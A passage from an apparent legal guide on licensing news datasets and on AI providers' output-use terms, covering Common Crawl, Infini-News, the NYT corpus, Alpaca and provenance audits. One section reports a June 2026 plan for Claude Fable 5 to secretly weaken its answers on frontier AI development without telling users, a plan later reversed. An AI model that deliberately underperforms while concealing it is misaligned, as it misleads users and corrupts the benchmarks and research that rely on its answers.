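Missing pages can change results as well as shrink the data. Kim's test set has 2,740 articles. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 55.1 on word overlap with the outlet's own summaries, and the best trained model scored 56.6. If a fifth of the test pages vanished, and the model would have scored six points above its average on those pages, its average on the rest would fall by 1.5 points, which is its entire lead over copying. A later researcher might conclude that the model is no better than copying, even though only the test set had changed.

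A group can publish a fingerprint of each article, a short code that software computes from the whole text. If a user's copy produces a different code, the user knows that the text has changed, but not what changed. Even a corrected comma will alter the code.

### NewsEdits: permission from the trackers

News pages often change while keeping the same address. The NewsEdits dataset comes from software that activists built to record those changes. *NewsEdits* (2021), a technical report on the data, explains that the software monitors article addresses and downloads the text again whenever a new version appears. The dataset covers 2006 to 2021 and includes The New York Times, the Associated Press, Reuters and the BBC. A list of links could not replace it, because a script that fetched those pages today would get at most the latest version of each.

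Spangher and colleagues (2022) report in *NewsEdits* that they asked permission from the owners of two tracking projects, NewsSniffer and DiffEngine. Both projects had released their collections under open licences, one written for software and the other a Creative Commons licence that forbids sharing adapted versions. Neither project owned the newspapers' text, so their consent, like Kim's label, could not license it. The paper also describes the articles as "already published in the public domain". In law, that phrase refers to works without copyright, but an article on a public website is normally copyrighted.

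*Explaining Mixtures of Sources in News Articles* (Spangher, Youn and colleagues, 2024) states that the NewsEdits researchers "claim that they received permission from the publishers". The 2022 NewsEdits paper mentions no such permission, although Alexander Spangher is the first author of both. A researcher who read only the later paper would think the dataset much safer than the earlier one shows it to be. The 2024 paper adds that lawyers at a major media company judged the copyright risk low, but it doesn't name the company or give the lawyers' reasons, so other groups can't rely on that advice.

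The 2022 team asked the researchers on two earlier studies of news edits why they had not published their data. The researchers replied that doing so would infringe copyright.

Old versions also carry a risk unrelated to copyright. A newspaper may have changed a story because the first version was wrong or defamed someone, and a dataset of revisions republishes what the newspaper removed. The compilers say they made no concerted effort to look for libellous text.

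### Infini-News: a public index and gated text

Common Crawl, an American non-profit, copies billions of web pages a month and posts them for anyone to download. Since August 2016 it has also run a separate news archive, which finds articles through news sites' feeds and sitemaps. The raw files take up 180 terabytes, too much for most research groups to handle.

Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026), in *Infini-News*, describe a searchable version. Their software extracted the text of 1.357 billion articles up to April 2026 and labelled each one by language and, where possible, by country. By comparison, they count 1.12 billion articles in Factiva, a commercial news database, over the same period.

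The team released the parts of the project on different terms:

- The code has the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.
- The metadata has a CC BY 4.0 licence.
- A public search service takes a phrase and returns pointers to the matching records, without their text.
- The article text is behind a gate. Applicants must have an institutional affiliation, state a research purpose and commit to academic use only.

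This division is more accurate than a single label on the whole dataset, because the team licenses what it made and states that the publishers keep their copyright in the articles.

The search uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the archive, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each one. All occurrences of "the council voted" are next to each other in the list, so the software can find the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list. The median search of the full archive takes about six milliseconds.

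One of the two index versions the team built is an FM-index, a compressed structure from which software can regenerate the original text. The paper describes the index files as downloadable and mentions gated access only for the corpus. If the index files are open, a skilled user could rebuild articles from them, much as Fronzetti Colladon and Vestrelli did from GDELT's fragments.

Lazzaroni and colleagues intend the gate to keep the release within the research exceptions that most countries recognise. That is optimistic for Europe, because access is open to any affiliated researcher with a suitable project, which goes well beyond what Germany's rule on sharing copies in joint research allows. The gate would help more in an American fair use defence, though a publisher could answer that universities already pay for Factiva. The team also makes each user responsible for complying with copyright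 law.

The gate has little effect on companies, which can take the same pages directly from Common Crawl. It mainly keeps out people without an institutional affiliation, such as freelance journalists and independent researchers.

Infini-News makes it easier to repeat a study than a list of web addresses does. A group that has labelled 4,000 articles about bridge closures can publish the record numbers with its labels, and anyone with access to the corpus can look up exactly the same text. The archive holds each page as the crawler found it, usually soon after publication, so later edits and dead links don't affect the text. This depends on the corpus staying online, and the team has promised yearly updates for at least five years. If the corpus disappeared, as NELA did, researchers could still, with effort, use the records' original Common Crawl identifiers to find the pages in the raw archive,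 provided Common Crawl keeps them.

### What happens when publishers ask Common Crawl to remove articles

Publishers have been asking Common Crawl to remove their articles, with less effect than many expected. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Common Crawl agreed to remove The New York Times' content and confirmed a similar request on behalf of Danish publishers. In November 2025, The Atlantic reported that articles from the Times and the Danish publishers were still in the archive. The investigation, by Alex Reisner, also found millions of paywalled articles there, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

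Common Crawl rejected the accusation that it had lied to publishers. It says in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that it can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. It says a "no captures" result reflects how the index works and doesn't confirm that the page has been removed from the archive files.

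Common Crawl concedes here what matters most to publishers, that anyone who downloads the older files still receives the articles, whatever the search tool shows. Keeping the files unchanged is good archival practice, and studies that cite them depend on it, but Common Crawl could publish replacement files without the disputed pages. The expense of doing so for an archive of many petabytes more likely explains why it hasn't than any technical impossibility.

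Common Crawl also denies going behind paywalls. Both accounts can be accurate, because some news sites send the full article to every visitor and then use a browser script to hide it from non-subscribers. A crawler that doesn't run the script gets the whole text without logging in. A European group's lawful access to such a copy would still be doubtful.

On 29 April 2026, the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for American newspapers and magazines, wrote to Common Crawl about 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, that had opted out, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Its demands included removal on request and terms that prohibit using the archive for AI, according to MediaPost's *Lecturing Common Crawl*. In the alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, its president,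 Danielle Coffey, accused Common Crawl of taking articles without permission and failing to honour opt-outs.

In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, Tobitt reports. Digital Content Next alleged that Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed that it was complying with removal instructions, then later said that the cost of technical problems had prevented it from doing so. It also raised the possibility of a misrepresentation claim. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, declined to comment.

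Common Crawl publishes a registry of sites that have opted out, and a single entry from the News/Media Alliance covers more than 900 news websites. Common Crawl says many users of its data don't know about the legal notices it has received. A research group that starts from the archive should check its list of outlets against the registry. Ignoring the registry would make it harder to plead good faith later, and an EU court might treat an entry as evidence that a site had opted out of data mining by companies.

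Removal at the source wouldn't affect copies that other people have made. The Danish Rights Alliance points to C4, a dataset Google built from Common Crawl, which people downloaded almost 200,000 times from Hugging Face in two months. Lazzaroni and colleagues say they applied no source filtering of their own, so an outlet that wants to leave Infini-News may have to ask them directly. Compilers can make such requests easy to honour by recording the outlet for every article and publishing a dated, numbered version each time they delete an article.

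### The New York Times Annotated Corpus: a licence and its withdrawal

A publisher's licence avoids most of these disputes. The New York Times supplied the articles for *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* (Sandhaus, 2008), and the Linguistic Data Consortium, a University of Pennsylvania body that distributes language data, licensed them to researchers. According to its catalogue description, the corpus contains over 1.8 million articles from January 1987 to June 2007 and more than 650,000 summaries written by library scientists.

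ISLRN's *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* (2014), an entry in a registry of language resources, lists a fee of $300 for organisations outside the consortium and a reduced fee of $200.

The Linguistic Data Consortium's *User License Agreement for The New York Times Annotated Corpus* allowed an organisation to use the articles only for non-commercial language education, research and technology development. The organisation could not publish, retransmit, display or redistribute them, except for limited excerpts in papers and reports about its results, with a copyright notice naming the newspaper.

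The 2008 licence for the New York Times Annotated Corpus is granted to organisations, so a researcher who moves to a university without a licence can't take the corpus along. Licensed universities can publish results, but they can't send their copies to another university. Sending the articles to a commercial model for summarising is hard to reconcile with the ban on retransmission. The licence allows limited excerpts in a document describing results, but a dataset of 20,000 extracted sentences is unlikely to qualify.

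The newspaper could also stop licensing the corpus to new users. The Linguistic Data Consortium announced in its *LDC February 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the data provider had withdrawn the corpus, and the catalogue now lists it as unavailable. Existing licensees may continue under their agreements. The announcement came less than two months after the Times sued OpenAI, but it gives no reason for the withdrawal, and the timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

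Three other datasets were withdrawn with it because they contained text from the corpus. One of them, a set of over 20,000 sentences in which annotators had marked names of people, places and organisations, had been released three months earlier. If its makers had published the labels separately, with each label's position in the original text, the labels could have stayed available. A group negotiating with a newspaper should ask for two rights that these researchers lacked: to publish its own annotations separately and to keep them online if the newspaper ends the licence.

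The withdrawal also affects the fair use argument. While a $300 licence was on sale, a university that posted the same articles would have struggled to deny that it was undercutting a market. A researcher who wants the corpus today can say that no such licence exists. The Times could reply that it still licenses its archive in other ways, and a refusal to sell doesn't by itself make copying fair.

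### What a non-commercial licence does to later users

Many research groups release their work under CC BY-NC out of caution, but the label creates problems for later users, as a Dutch project shows. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the public part of the training data for GPT-NL, a language model for Dutch. This part contains 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus includes, and the team released it under CC BY.

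The team excluded all data under non-commercial licences because it wanted companies to be able to use the corpus. It also excluded data under Creative Commons no-derivatives and share-alike licences, because the law hasn't settled whether a model is an adapted version of its training data and the team chose to assume that it is. On that assumption, a no-derivatives licence would forbid training, and a share-alike licence would oblige developers to release their models on the same terms.

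Because of that assumption, the team left out Wikipedia, which uses a share-alike licence, and turned to Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone may reuse. Scripts turned its entries into Dutch sentences and a model rewrote them, but according to the paper the result remained below human quality.

If the university group with 20,000 articles writes its own topic labels and releases them under CC BY-NC, a project run like GPT-NL would leave the labels out, even if it wanted them for a model that Dutch schools could use. A less careful company might use them anyway. Creative Commons licences don't restrict uses that copyright law already permits, so in the EU the company might argue that Article 4 lets it mine the file unless the group has opted out. The non-commercial condition therefore mainly deters users who read licences carefully.

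A group may still have good reason for the restriction, for example if a newspaper permits a release only on that condition or if the group wants companies to ask and pay. Otherwise, applying CC BY to the group's own labels and no licence to the articles is clearer and more useful.

The GPT-NL team was equally cautious about labels that other people had applied. It kept only Common Crawl pages that had a permissive licence in the site's header or footer. It warns that even such a notice may cover something else, such as the icons on the page. Similarly, it is a mistake to read the Apache label on Naver-News-KO as covering the articles.

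### Comparing the methods

| Method | Legal risk to the group | Cost to users | Can others repeat the study? | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open text (Naver-News-KO) | High | Almost none | Yes, until the host removes the file | Nobody, though careful users may stay away |
| Links and a script | Low | Download time and repairs to the script | Partly, because pages vanish and change | Users whom the sites block or whose copying no rule excuses |
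| Gated text (Infini-News) | Moderate, and uncertain in Europe | An application and storage space | Yes, while the archive lasts | Companies and people without an institution |
| Record numbers from a shared archive | Low | Access to the archive | Yes, while the archive lasts | Anyone the archive turns away |
| Publisher's licence (New York Times) | Low if the group keeps to the terms | $200 to $300 in this case | Only among licensees | Everyone without a licence, and all newcomers since 2024 |

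Gated platforms exclude different people depending on who runs them. AI Hub, a Korean platform with far larger summarisation datasets, requires users to register as Korean residents, which Kim gives as a reason people turned to openly posted collections like Naver-News-KO. Overly narrow access rules can push researchers towards the legally riskiest datasets.

A small university group rarely has to choose a single method. For its 20,000 articles, it could publish links, fingerprints and its own labels, and add record numbers for any articles that also appear in Infini-News. It could keep the full text on its own server and share it with people who need to check a result, as far as its national law allows. This takes more work than posting one file, because someone has to maintain the script and answer requests. Some readers would still be unable to repeat the study in full, particularly where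 an article has vanished from the web and no archive holds it. For studies that depend on exact wording, it may be better to start with a corpus that others can license or look up, even if it covers fewer newspapers.

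## The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: what users may do with outputs

A research group can keep a newspaper's wording out of its dataset by publishing only links and labels. But if a commercial model wrote the labels, or summaries and questions to go with them, the group must also follow the provider's contract. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have one contract for businesses and developers and another for individuals. A student who pastes articles into a personal ChatGPT account has therefore agreed to different rules from a laboratory that pays for access to an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model.

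The companies revise these contracts, so the dates matter. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks policy changes, dates OpenAI's business agreement to 1 January 2026 and last captured it on 21 October (*OpenAI Business Terms*). The agreement's ownership clause matches the one in the 1 May 2025 version, which OpenAI posted in full. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, repeats the 2025 version's ban on competing models word for word. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for individuals outside Europe, took effect on 1 January.

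As of 23 November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* showed no effective date. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025 and was still online in June 2026. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 23 March.

| Contract | Who owns the output | What users may not build | Exemptions in the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Customer | Models that compete with OpenAI's products | Undistributed classifiers and embedding models; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
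| OpenAI, individual | User | Models that compete with OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic, commercial | Customer, with a condition | Competing products, including competing models | None without Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, consumer | User, with a condition | Competing products, including "any" AI model | None |
| Google, Gemini API | Google claims no ownership | Models that compete with the service | None |

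### Who owns the output

OpenAI transfers to the customer all its rights in the output, "if any". It includes that qualification because in many countries nobody owns copyright in model-written text. OpenAI also promises on a help page not to claim copyright over what the API generates. Other customers may receive similar answers, which OpenAI treats as belonging to those customers. Google promises not to claim ownership but does not transfer any rights, which leaves the customer in much the same position.

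Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer owns the outputs, but the transfer of Anthropic's own rights is "subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms". The consumer terms have the same condition. Anthropic might therefore argue that the transfer never happened if a customer broke the terms. That argument is harder to make under the commercial terms, where Anthropic also disclaims any rights it receives in the customer's content. The condition would matter most in a country such as the United Kingdom, where there may be a copyright in the outputs to transfer.

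### What counts as a competing model

None of these contracts defines "compete". A classifier that sorts articles by topic is a very different product from ChatGPT, while a small chatbot trained on ChatGPT's answers competes with it directly. A summariser is an intermediate case, because people also use ChatGPT to summarise news.

Google's cloud terms have included two rules against developing competing models. *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, a copy of the 2024 terms on a Japanese site for developers, includes a rule against using an AI service to develop models that compete with that service. A separate rule barred customers from using generated output to develop models that compete with any Google service or software. Google sells so many services that the second rule could cover almost any useful model.

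The contracts also differ on what the customer must not do. OpenAI's customers may not "use Output" to develop competing models. Anthropic's may not access the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". If a group generates summaries for a study of news style and decides a year later to train a chatbot on them, OpenAI's wording clearly covers the training. Under Anthropic's wording, the group could argue that it did not intend to build a competing product when it used the service, though Anthropic's published guidance treats training on outputs as the breach.

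OpenAI's business agreement has the clearest exemption. The 2025 version lets customers use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as they don't distribute the models or make them commercially available to third parties. Its examples are classifiers and embeddings (lists of numbers computed from text). An earlier OpenAI contract, the *Business Terms*, had the same exemption in plainer words.

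Suppose the imaginary group asks an OpenAI model to label its 20,000 articles by topic and trains a small classifier on the labels. If it keeps the classifier on its own server and uses it to sort two million more articles, the exemption applies. If it posts the classifier online, even for free, it loses the exemption because it has distributed the model. It would then have to argue that the classifier never competed with OpenAI's products. That argument is good for a propaganda detector but poor for a general embedding model, since OpenAI sells those. The exemption also weakens the argument a little, because OpenAI would hardly need to exempt classifiers if none of them competed with its products.

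Individual users don't get this exemption. OpenAI's terms for them also forbid extracting output automatically, so a script that collects 20,000 summaries from the ChatGPT website breaks the contract however the summaries are used. Anthropic's consumer terms bar automated access without an API key. They also forbid using the service to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". The plainer reading of this clause covers even a topic classifier, though a student could argue that "including" limits the ban to models that compete. A research group should do this work through a business account.

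### Anthropic's help page on training

Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, a help page online in July 2026, is in part more permissive than the contracts. It allows customers to train models that do not compete with Anthropic's, such as tools for sentiment analysis, categorisation, summarisation, information extraction, semantic search and anomaly detection. But it also prohibits "Using Outputs as training targets for models".

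A training target is the answer that a model learns to give. To train a summariser on the group's dataset, a developer gives it an article, compares its summary with Claude's, which is the target, and adjusts the model to bring the two closer together. A classifier trained on Claude's topic labels also uses them as targets, so the prohibition, taken literally, rules out most of what the permission allows.

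Anthropic probably means to prohibit using Claude's outputs as training targets only for models that compete with its own, because the list of prohibited uses follows a sentence about such models. A developer could then train a summariser on Claude's summaries. A stricter interpretation would allow Claude's text only as input, for example if Claude wrote practice articles and people wrote the summaries. This fits the word "targets", but few developers build summarisers that way, so the page's list of permitted tools would have little practical use. The page's introduction is even stricter, prohibiting the use of Anthropic's services to train AI models without written permission.

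Even on the generous interpretation, a summariser could fall under the page's ban on models "designed for open-ended text generation", because developers usually make one by adapting a general language model, which can often still hold a conversation. The help page may also not be binding, because the commercial terms are written as the parties' entire understanding and do not list the page by name. The page is good evidence of what Anthropic tolerates, but a group that plans to release a summariser should get written permission.

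### The companies' reasons and the June 2026 dispute

On its help page, Anthropic gives safety and commercial reasons for the restriction. A model trained on Claude's outputs may lack Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic cannot see how people use it. Anthropic also objects to customers using its investment to build direct competitors.

The commercial reason fits the rules better than the safety reason. Anthropic allows an information extraction tool trained on Claude's answers, though it lacks Claude's safeguards, while a competitor that adds thorough safeguards is still in breach. Anthropic could reply that a narrow tool can do less harm than a general chatbot, which is true of most of the tools on its list. Critics can also point out that the companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and now forbid others to do the same with their models' outputs.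 The companies would answer that they rely on an agreement the customer accepted, much as newspapers do with their websites' terms. That answer is consistent, but it makes it harder for them to dismiss the newspapers' terms.

The argument became public in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model described new limits on help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. According to the original passage, quoted by Willison (2026), the limits covered requests about topics such as the early stages of training, training infrastructure and chip design. Anthropic would weaken the model's answers to these requests without telling the user.

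Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile".

This was a change to the model's behaviour, though researchers who work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, could easily have taken it for a new contractual ban. According to the original passage, developing competing models "already violates our Terms of Service", and the commercial terms of November 2026 contain no clause about open-weight models or research on them. The same question, whether the model competes, applies to a university that releases an open chatbot trained on Claude's answers and to a company that sells a closed one.

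Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company dropped the hidden limits within 48 hours and now visibly passes affected requests to another model, Opus 4.8. The post defends Anthropic's wish to keep rivals from using its models, even if the motive is partly commercial, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake.

The hidden version of the limits would have damaged some research datasets. For example, a benchmark of AI engineering questions could have recorded deliberately weakened answers as the model's best answers. Summaries of council meetings would not have triggered the limits.

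### Google's rules for preview models and search results

Google sometimes offers models to cloud customers before it considers them ready for general use. Under Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, as of 20 November 2026, customers may use these models only for evaluation and testing, and may not "disclose Generated Output to a third party" without Google's written permission, which can be in the product's documentation or the order form. The ban has no exception for research, so without permission a research group could not show a sample summary to a journal's reviewer, or probably even to a co-author at another university.

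The ban dates back to at least May 2023. A version from September 2025 did not excuse any models. By April 2026 Google had excused twelve, and the November list has seventeen models and one research assistant:

- **Text:** Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.
- **Images and video:** Gemini 3 Pro Image, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Imagen 4.0 upscale and Veo 3.1 Lite.
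- **Speech and music:** Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite TTS, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, Lyria 3 Clip and Lyria 3 Pro.
- **Other:** AlphaGenome 2, WeatherNext, Gemini Robotics ER 2.0, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 and the assistant Co-Scientist.

These exemptions apply only on Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly called Vertex AI. The list includes no Gemini 4 models. If Google labels one a preview on its cloud platform, the ban applies unless the documentation lifts it. Once a model leaves preview, these terms no longer cover it.

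The terms for the Gemini API, which Google offers separately to developers, do not include the disclosure ban. Google advises discretion before "relying on, publishing, or otherwise using" generated content, which implies that some customers will publish it. The rules for the same model can therefore differ depending on which Google service the group uses.

Gemini API customers who use grounding, Google's web search feature, may not analyse the search-based answers, train on them, or let users build a database from them. Google allows some storage, such as for an app's chat history or, for up to two years, to check how the app displays the answers, but neither purpose covers a research dataset. A group that wants to keep the answers should supply the articles itself and leave search switched off.

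### What customers promise about the articles

Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic promise that they have the rights and permissions they need to submit their text. A group that copies articles under fair use or a research exception can argue that it needs no further permission from the newspapers, unless a database contract forbids sending the articles to third parties.

Both providers offer to cover some copyright claims against their customers, but not claims that arise from material the customer submitted. The customer has to cover claims against the provider over that material. If a newspaper sued Anthropic over articles that the group had sent for summarising, Anthropic could pass the cost to the university, and the contract's limit on damages would not apply. OpenAI's standard agreement requires something similar of the customer, but its version for US government buyers does not.

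Customers who use Google's unpaid service outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom grant Google a licence over the text they submit. A university cannot grant such a licence over a newspaper's articles. Google may also use the text to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it. Under its terms, Google does not use prompts to improve its products if the customer pays or is in one of those European regions.

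### Llama and DeepSeek: open-weight licences

A group can avoid sending articles to a provider by running an open-weight model on its own computers. It then has to follow the model's licence, and licences vary widely. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models' output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped the ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Since then, anyone who trains a model on Llama's output and distributes it has had to start the new model's name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama".

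The older licences stayed the same. A dataset that mixes summaries from Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 contains text made under both rules, so the group should record which model wrote each summary.

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further in January 2025, when it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a short software licence with almost no conditions. It expressly allowed distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, for both R1 and answers from its own API. DeepSeek adapted some of the smaller models released alongside R1 from Llama, so Meta's licence still applies to those.

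These permissions cover only the model developer's own claims, not the newspaper's copyright. If the group uses an open-weight model through a hosting company, it also has to check that company's terms.

### Printing examples, posting a benchmark, posting a training set

All these contracts except Google's preview terms allow a paper to print a few examples of output, although search-based Gemini answers need care because customers may display them only to the person who asked. OpenAI welcomes research publications about its API in its *Sharing & publication policy*, which is part of its business agreement. Under the policy, people who share output must review it, put their name to it and label it clearly as AI-generated. The policy's sample wording names GPT-3, so OpenAI has in effect permitted customers to disclose their use of its models, even though the business agreement, taken literally,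 bars them from putting OpenAI's name on their websites without written permission.

A benchmark is a set of test questions and answers for measuring how well models perform. None of the general terms forbids posting a benchmark, and a group that posts one has not built a model. Companies use benchmarks when developing competing models, so a provider could argue that the group was helping them, but that argument is weak for a test that anyone can use on any model.

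OpenAI's review rule is the more practical concern. The group's dataset has 60,000 generated texts, with one summary and two questions per article. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take 500 hours. The policy states this rule for social media and livestreams but doesn't repeat it in the part about research, so it may not apply to datasets. Even so, a benchmark of 1,000 questions that people have checked is easier to defend, and probably more useful, than 60,000 unchecked texts.

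Posting a training set carries the most risk, and the contracts differ most on it. OpenAI forbids the customer to develop competing models or to let the people using its account do so. Someone who downloads the file is neither the customer nor a user of its account, so posting it does not clearly break the agreement. Anthropic also forbids customers to "support any third party's attempt" at building a competitor. Posting a file of 20,000 articles with Claude's summaries, described as material for training chatbots, comes close to that. Describing the same file as a resource for studying news summaries is safer, though a provider could still object if the file's format and size suit training better than analysis. Google makes Gemini API customers responsible for how others use the generated content they share with them, which could include training a rival model.

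A group breaches its own contract directly if it trains a competing model on its dataset of outputs, as many dataset papers do to show that the data is useful. This is true whatever the contracts mean for people who download the dataset.

The financial risk of a breach is usually small. OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a group that spent $400 on API calls in that time would owe at most that much. OpenAI lifts its limit for wilful misconduct, which could include knowingly breaking the ban. Either company can also suspend the group's account or seek a court order, and losing access halfway through a project could harm the group more than paying damages.

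For a training set, it's therefore simpler to have DeepSeek's R1 or a Llama model from 3.1 onwards write the text, if its summaries are good enough. The group can still check a sample with a commercial model, provided it keeps that model's corrections out of the published file.

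## Stanford Alpaca and later disputes: whether output restrictions bind anyone else

In March 2023 a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, a language model that follows written instructions, along with the 52,002 examples used to train it. An OpenAI model had written the examples, and OpenAI's terms banned customers from using its output to develop competing models. Many others have since built datasets the same way, and each has had to decide what to tell people who download the data but never agreed to OpenAI's terms.

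### How Stanford licensed Alpaca

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) describe showing 175 human-written tasks to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples and asking it for more. Generating 52,000 new instructions and answers cost less than $500. Training Meta's small LLaMA 7B model on them took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

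The group restricted Alpaca to academic research and gave three reasons. Meta had released LLaMA under a non-commercial licence, OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models, and the group had not designed adequate safety measures.

A non-commercial condition does not match OpenAI's ban, which depends on whether a model competes with OpenAI. A university's free general chatbot may compete with ChatGPT, while a company's paid invoice-sorting software probably doesn't. OpenAI's clause has no exemption for academics. If Alpaca competed with text-davinci-003, the Stanford group broke its agreement with OpenAI by training the model, whatever licence it chose afterwards. The group later took down Alpaca's public demo, citing hosting costs and weak content filters, and did not mention any complaint from OpenAI.

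Alpaca's repository also gives conflicting terms. The front page of Stanford Alpaca puts the dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0. The datasheet, Stanford Alpaca's *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, lists an Open Data Commons licence that allows commercial use with credit, but includes a request not to use the data commercially in competition with OpenAI. Its answer to whether any third party has imposed restrictions on the data is "no". The datasheet would therefore allow a company to train an invoice sorter on Alpaca, while the front page would prohibit it.

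### From non-commercial licences to Apache 2.0

Some later dataset makers followed Stanford's example and then regretted it. BramVanroy (2024), a Hugging Face user who publishes Dutch training data, described months of worry over OpenAI's terms in an April post, *New license for datasets*. BramVanroy was unsure what "competing" meant, whether the ban applied to third parties and whether it was legal. BramVanroy had chosen non-commercial licences to be safe, and felt at a disadvantage against people who released the same kind of data under Apache 2.0.

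BramVanroy then moved five datasets to Apache 2.0. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and another user had noticed that the Azure terms did not explicitly include the ban. BramVanroy had made the recent datasets through Azure, but left the licence for older ones, made with GPT-3.5, undecided. The earlier, more cautious licence had led one reader's team to begin translating the same English originals again with a model that allowed commercial use, and the reader replied that they could now stop.

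This reasoning depends on the Azure contract. A contract that merely lacks a ban on training gives weaker protection than one that expressly allows it, and Microsoft could add a ban for later customers. Changing services also could not resolve concerns about the origin of the English datasets, because other researchers had used ChatGPT to generate one of them, UltraChat.

Hartford, who makes open models, argues more boldly in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that the ban applies only to the person who generated the text. On this view, that person owns the output under OpenAI's terms and may release it under Apache 2.0 or MIT, and anyone else may then train a competing model on it. The claim about who is bound is sound as a matter of contract. But in the United States the licence may do very little, because there is usually no copyright in the text to license.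 Hartford also says little about whether the person who posts the file risks breaching the terms.

### What the Data Provenance audits counted

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has measured how common these datasets are. Its audit (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*) covered 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections used to adapt language models. Legal experts and machine learning researchers traced each dataset through any repackaging to the people who first released it, and recorded the licence they had chosen. OpenAI's models had annotated about 12% of the datasets. OpenAI's terms were the second most common set of conditions in the audit, behind a Creative Commons share-alike licence.

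GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets. Tracing the datasets to their original sources reduced that share to about 30%. On Hugging Face, 27% of the licence labels were more permissive than the creators' terms. Mahari and colleagues suggest that contributors often mistook a project's code licence for one covering its data.

They report that 45.5% of the non-commercial and academic-only datasets were model-generated, against 12.8% of the commercially usable ones. Part of this gap arises because they counted OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence "for simplicity", while noting that the terms are a contract and may not bind third parties.

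The second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,717 text datasets and also examined the terms of the websites and models behind each one. By volume, only 21% of the text had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% belonged to datasets with at least one source that restricted commercial use. For 79% of the text, the dataset's own licence was permissive or missing while a source carried a restriction. Longpre and colleagues say the restrictions on text often came from OpenAI or another company with a ban on competing models.

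The 79% figure apparently counts a large dataset in full even if it mixes Wikipedia text with some ChatGPT answers, so it does not mean that most of the words came from restricted sources. Encyclopaedias, mainly Wikipedia, supplied more than one trillion of the 2.1 trillion tokens, and Wikipedia allows commercial use. The audit shows that dataset labels rarely list everything their sources require, but it does not establish whether those requirements are enforceable.

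Model-generated text also makes up a growing share of the datasets. In 2020 they contained less than a thousandth as much generated text as encyclopaedia text, and by 2024 about a tenth as much. OpenAI made four of the five models that dataset makers used most.

Some compilers now avoid the problem by leaving out generated text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, includes some existing question-answering and summarisation datasets. Its compilers used the Initiative's tools to keep only those with open licences, recognised public-domain sources and no model-written text. This is the safest choice, but it excludes many of the long answers and creative tasks that people use commercial models to write.

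### Whether a provider could sue its own customer

The most detailed legal analysis of these bans is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson, who teaches computer science and public affairs at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford. They argue that the bans are much weaker than they look, at least under US law.

Henderson and Lemley first argue that a provider cannot easily sue for copyright infringement over text that has no human author, and that most providers have given up any claim to the output anyway. Open-weight models may have the same problem. They doubt that copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, because training sets the weights largely automatically and the weights serve a function. If Henderson and Lemley are right, Meta would struggle to use copyright against a developer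 who trains on Llama's output and ignores the rule that the new model's name must include "Llama".

The provider would then have to sue for breach of contract. But contract law is state law, and section 301 of the federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. A company should not be able to use a contract to restrict copying of material that Congress left free for everyone to copy. US courts disagree about how far section 301 limits contract claims.

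Three cases show the range:

- In *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that barred commercial use of a database of telephone listings, which copyright did not protect. The court reasoned that a contract binds only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone.
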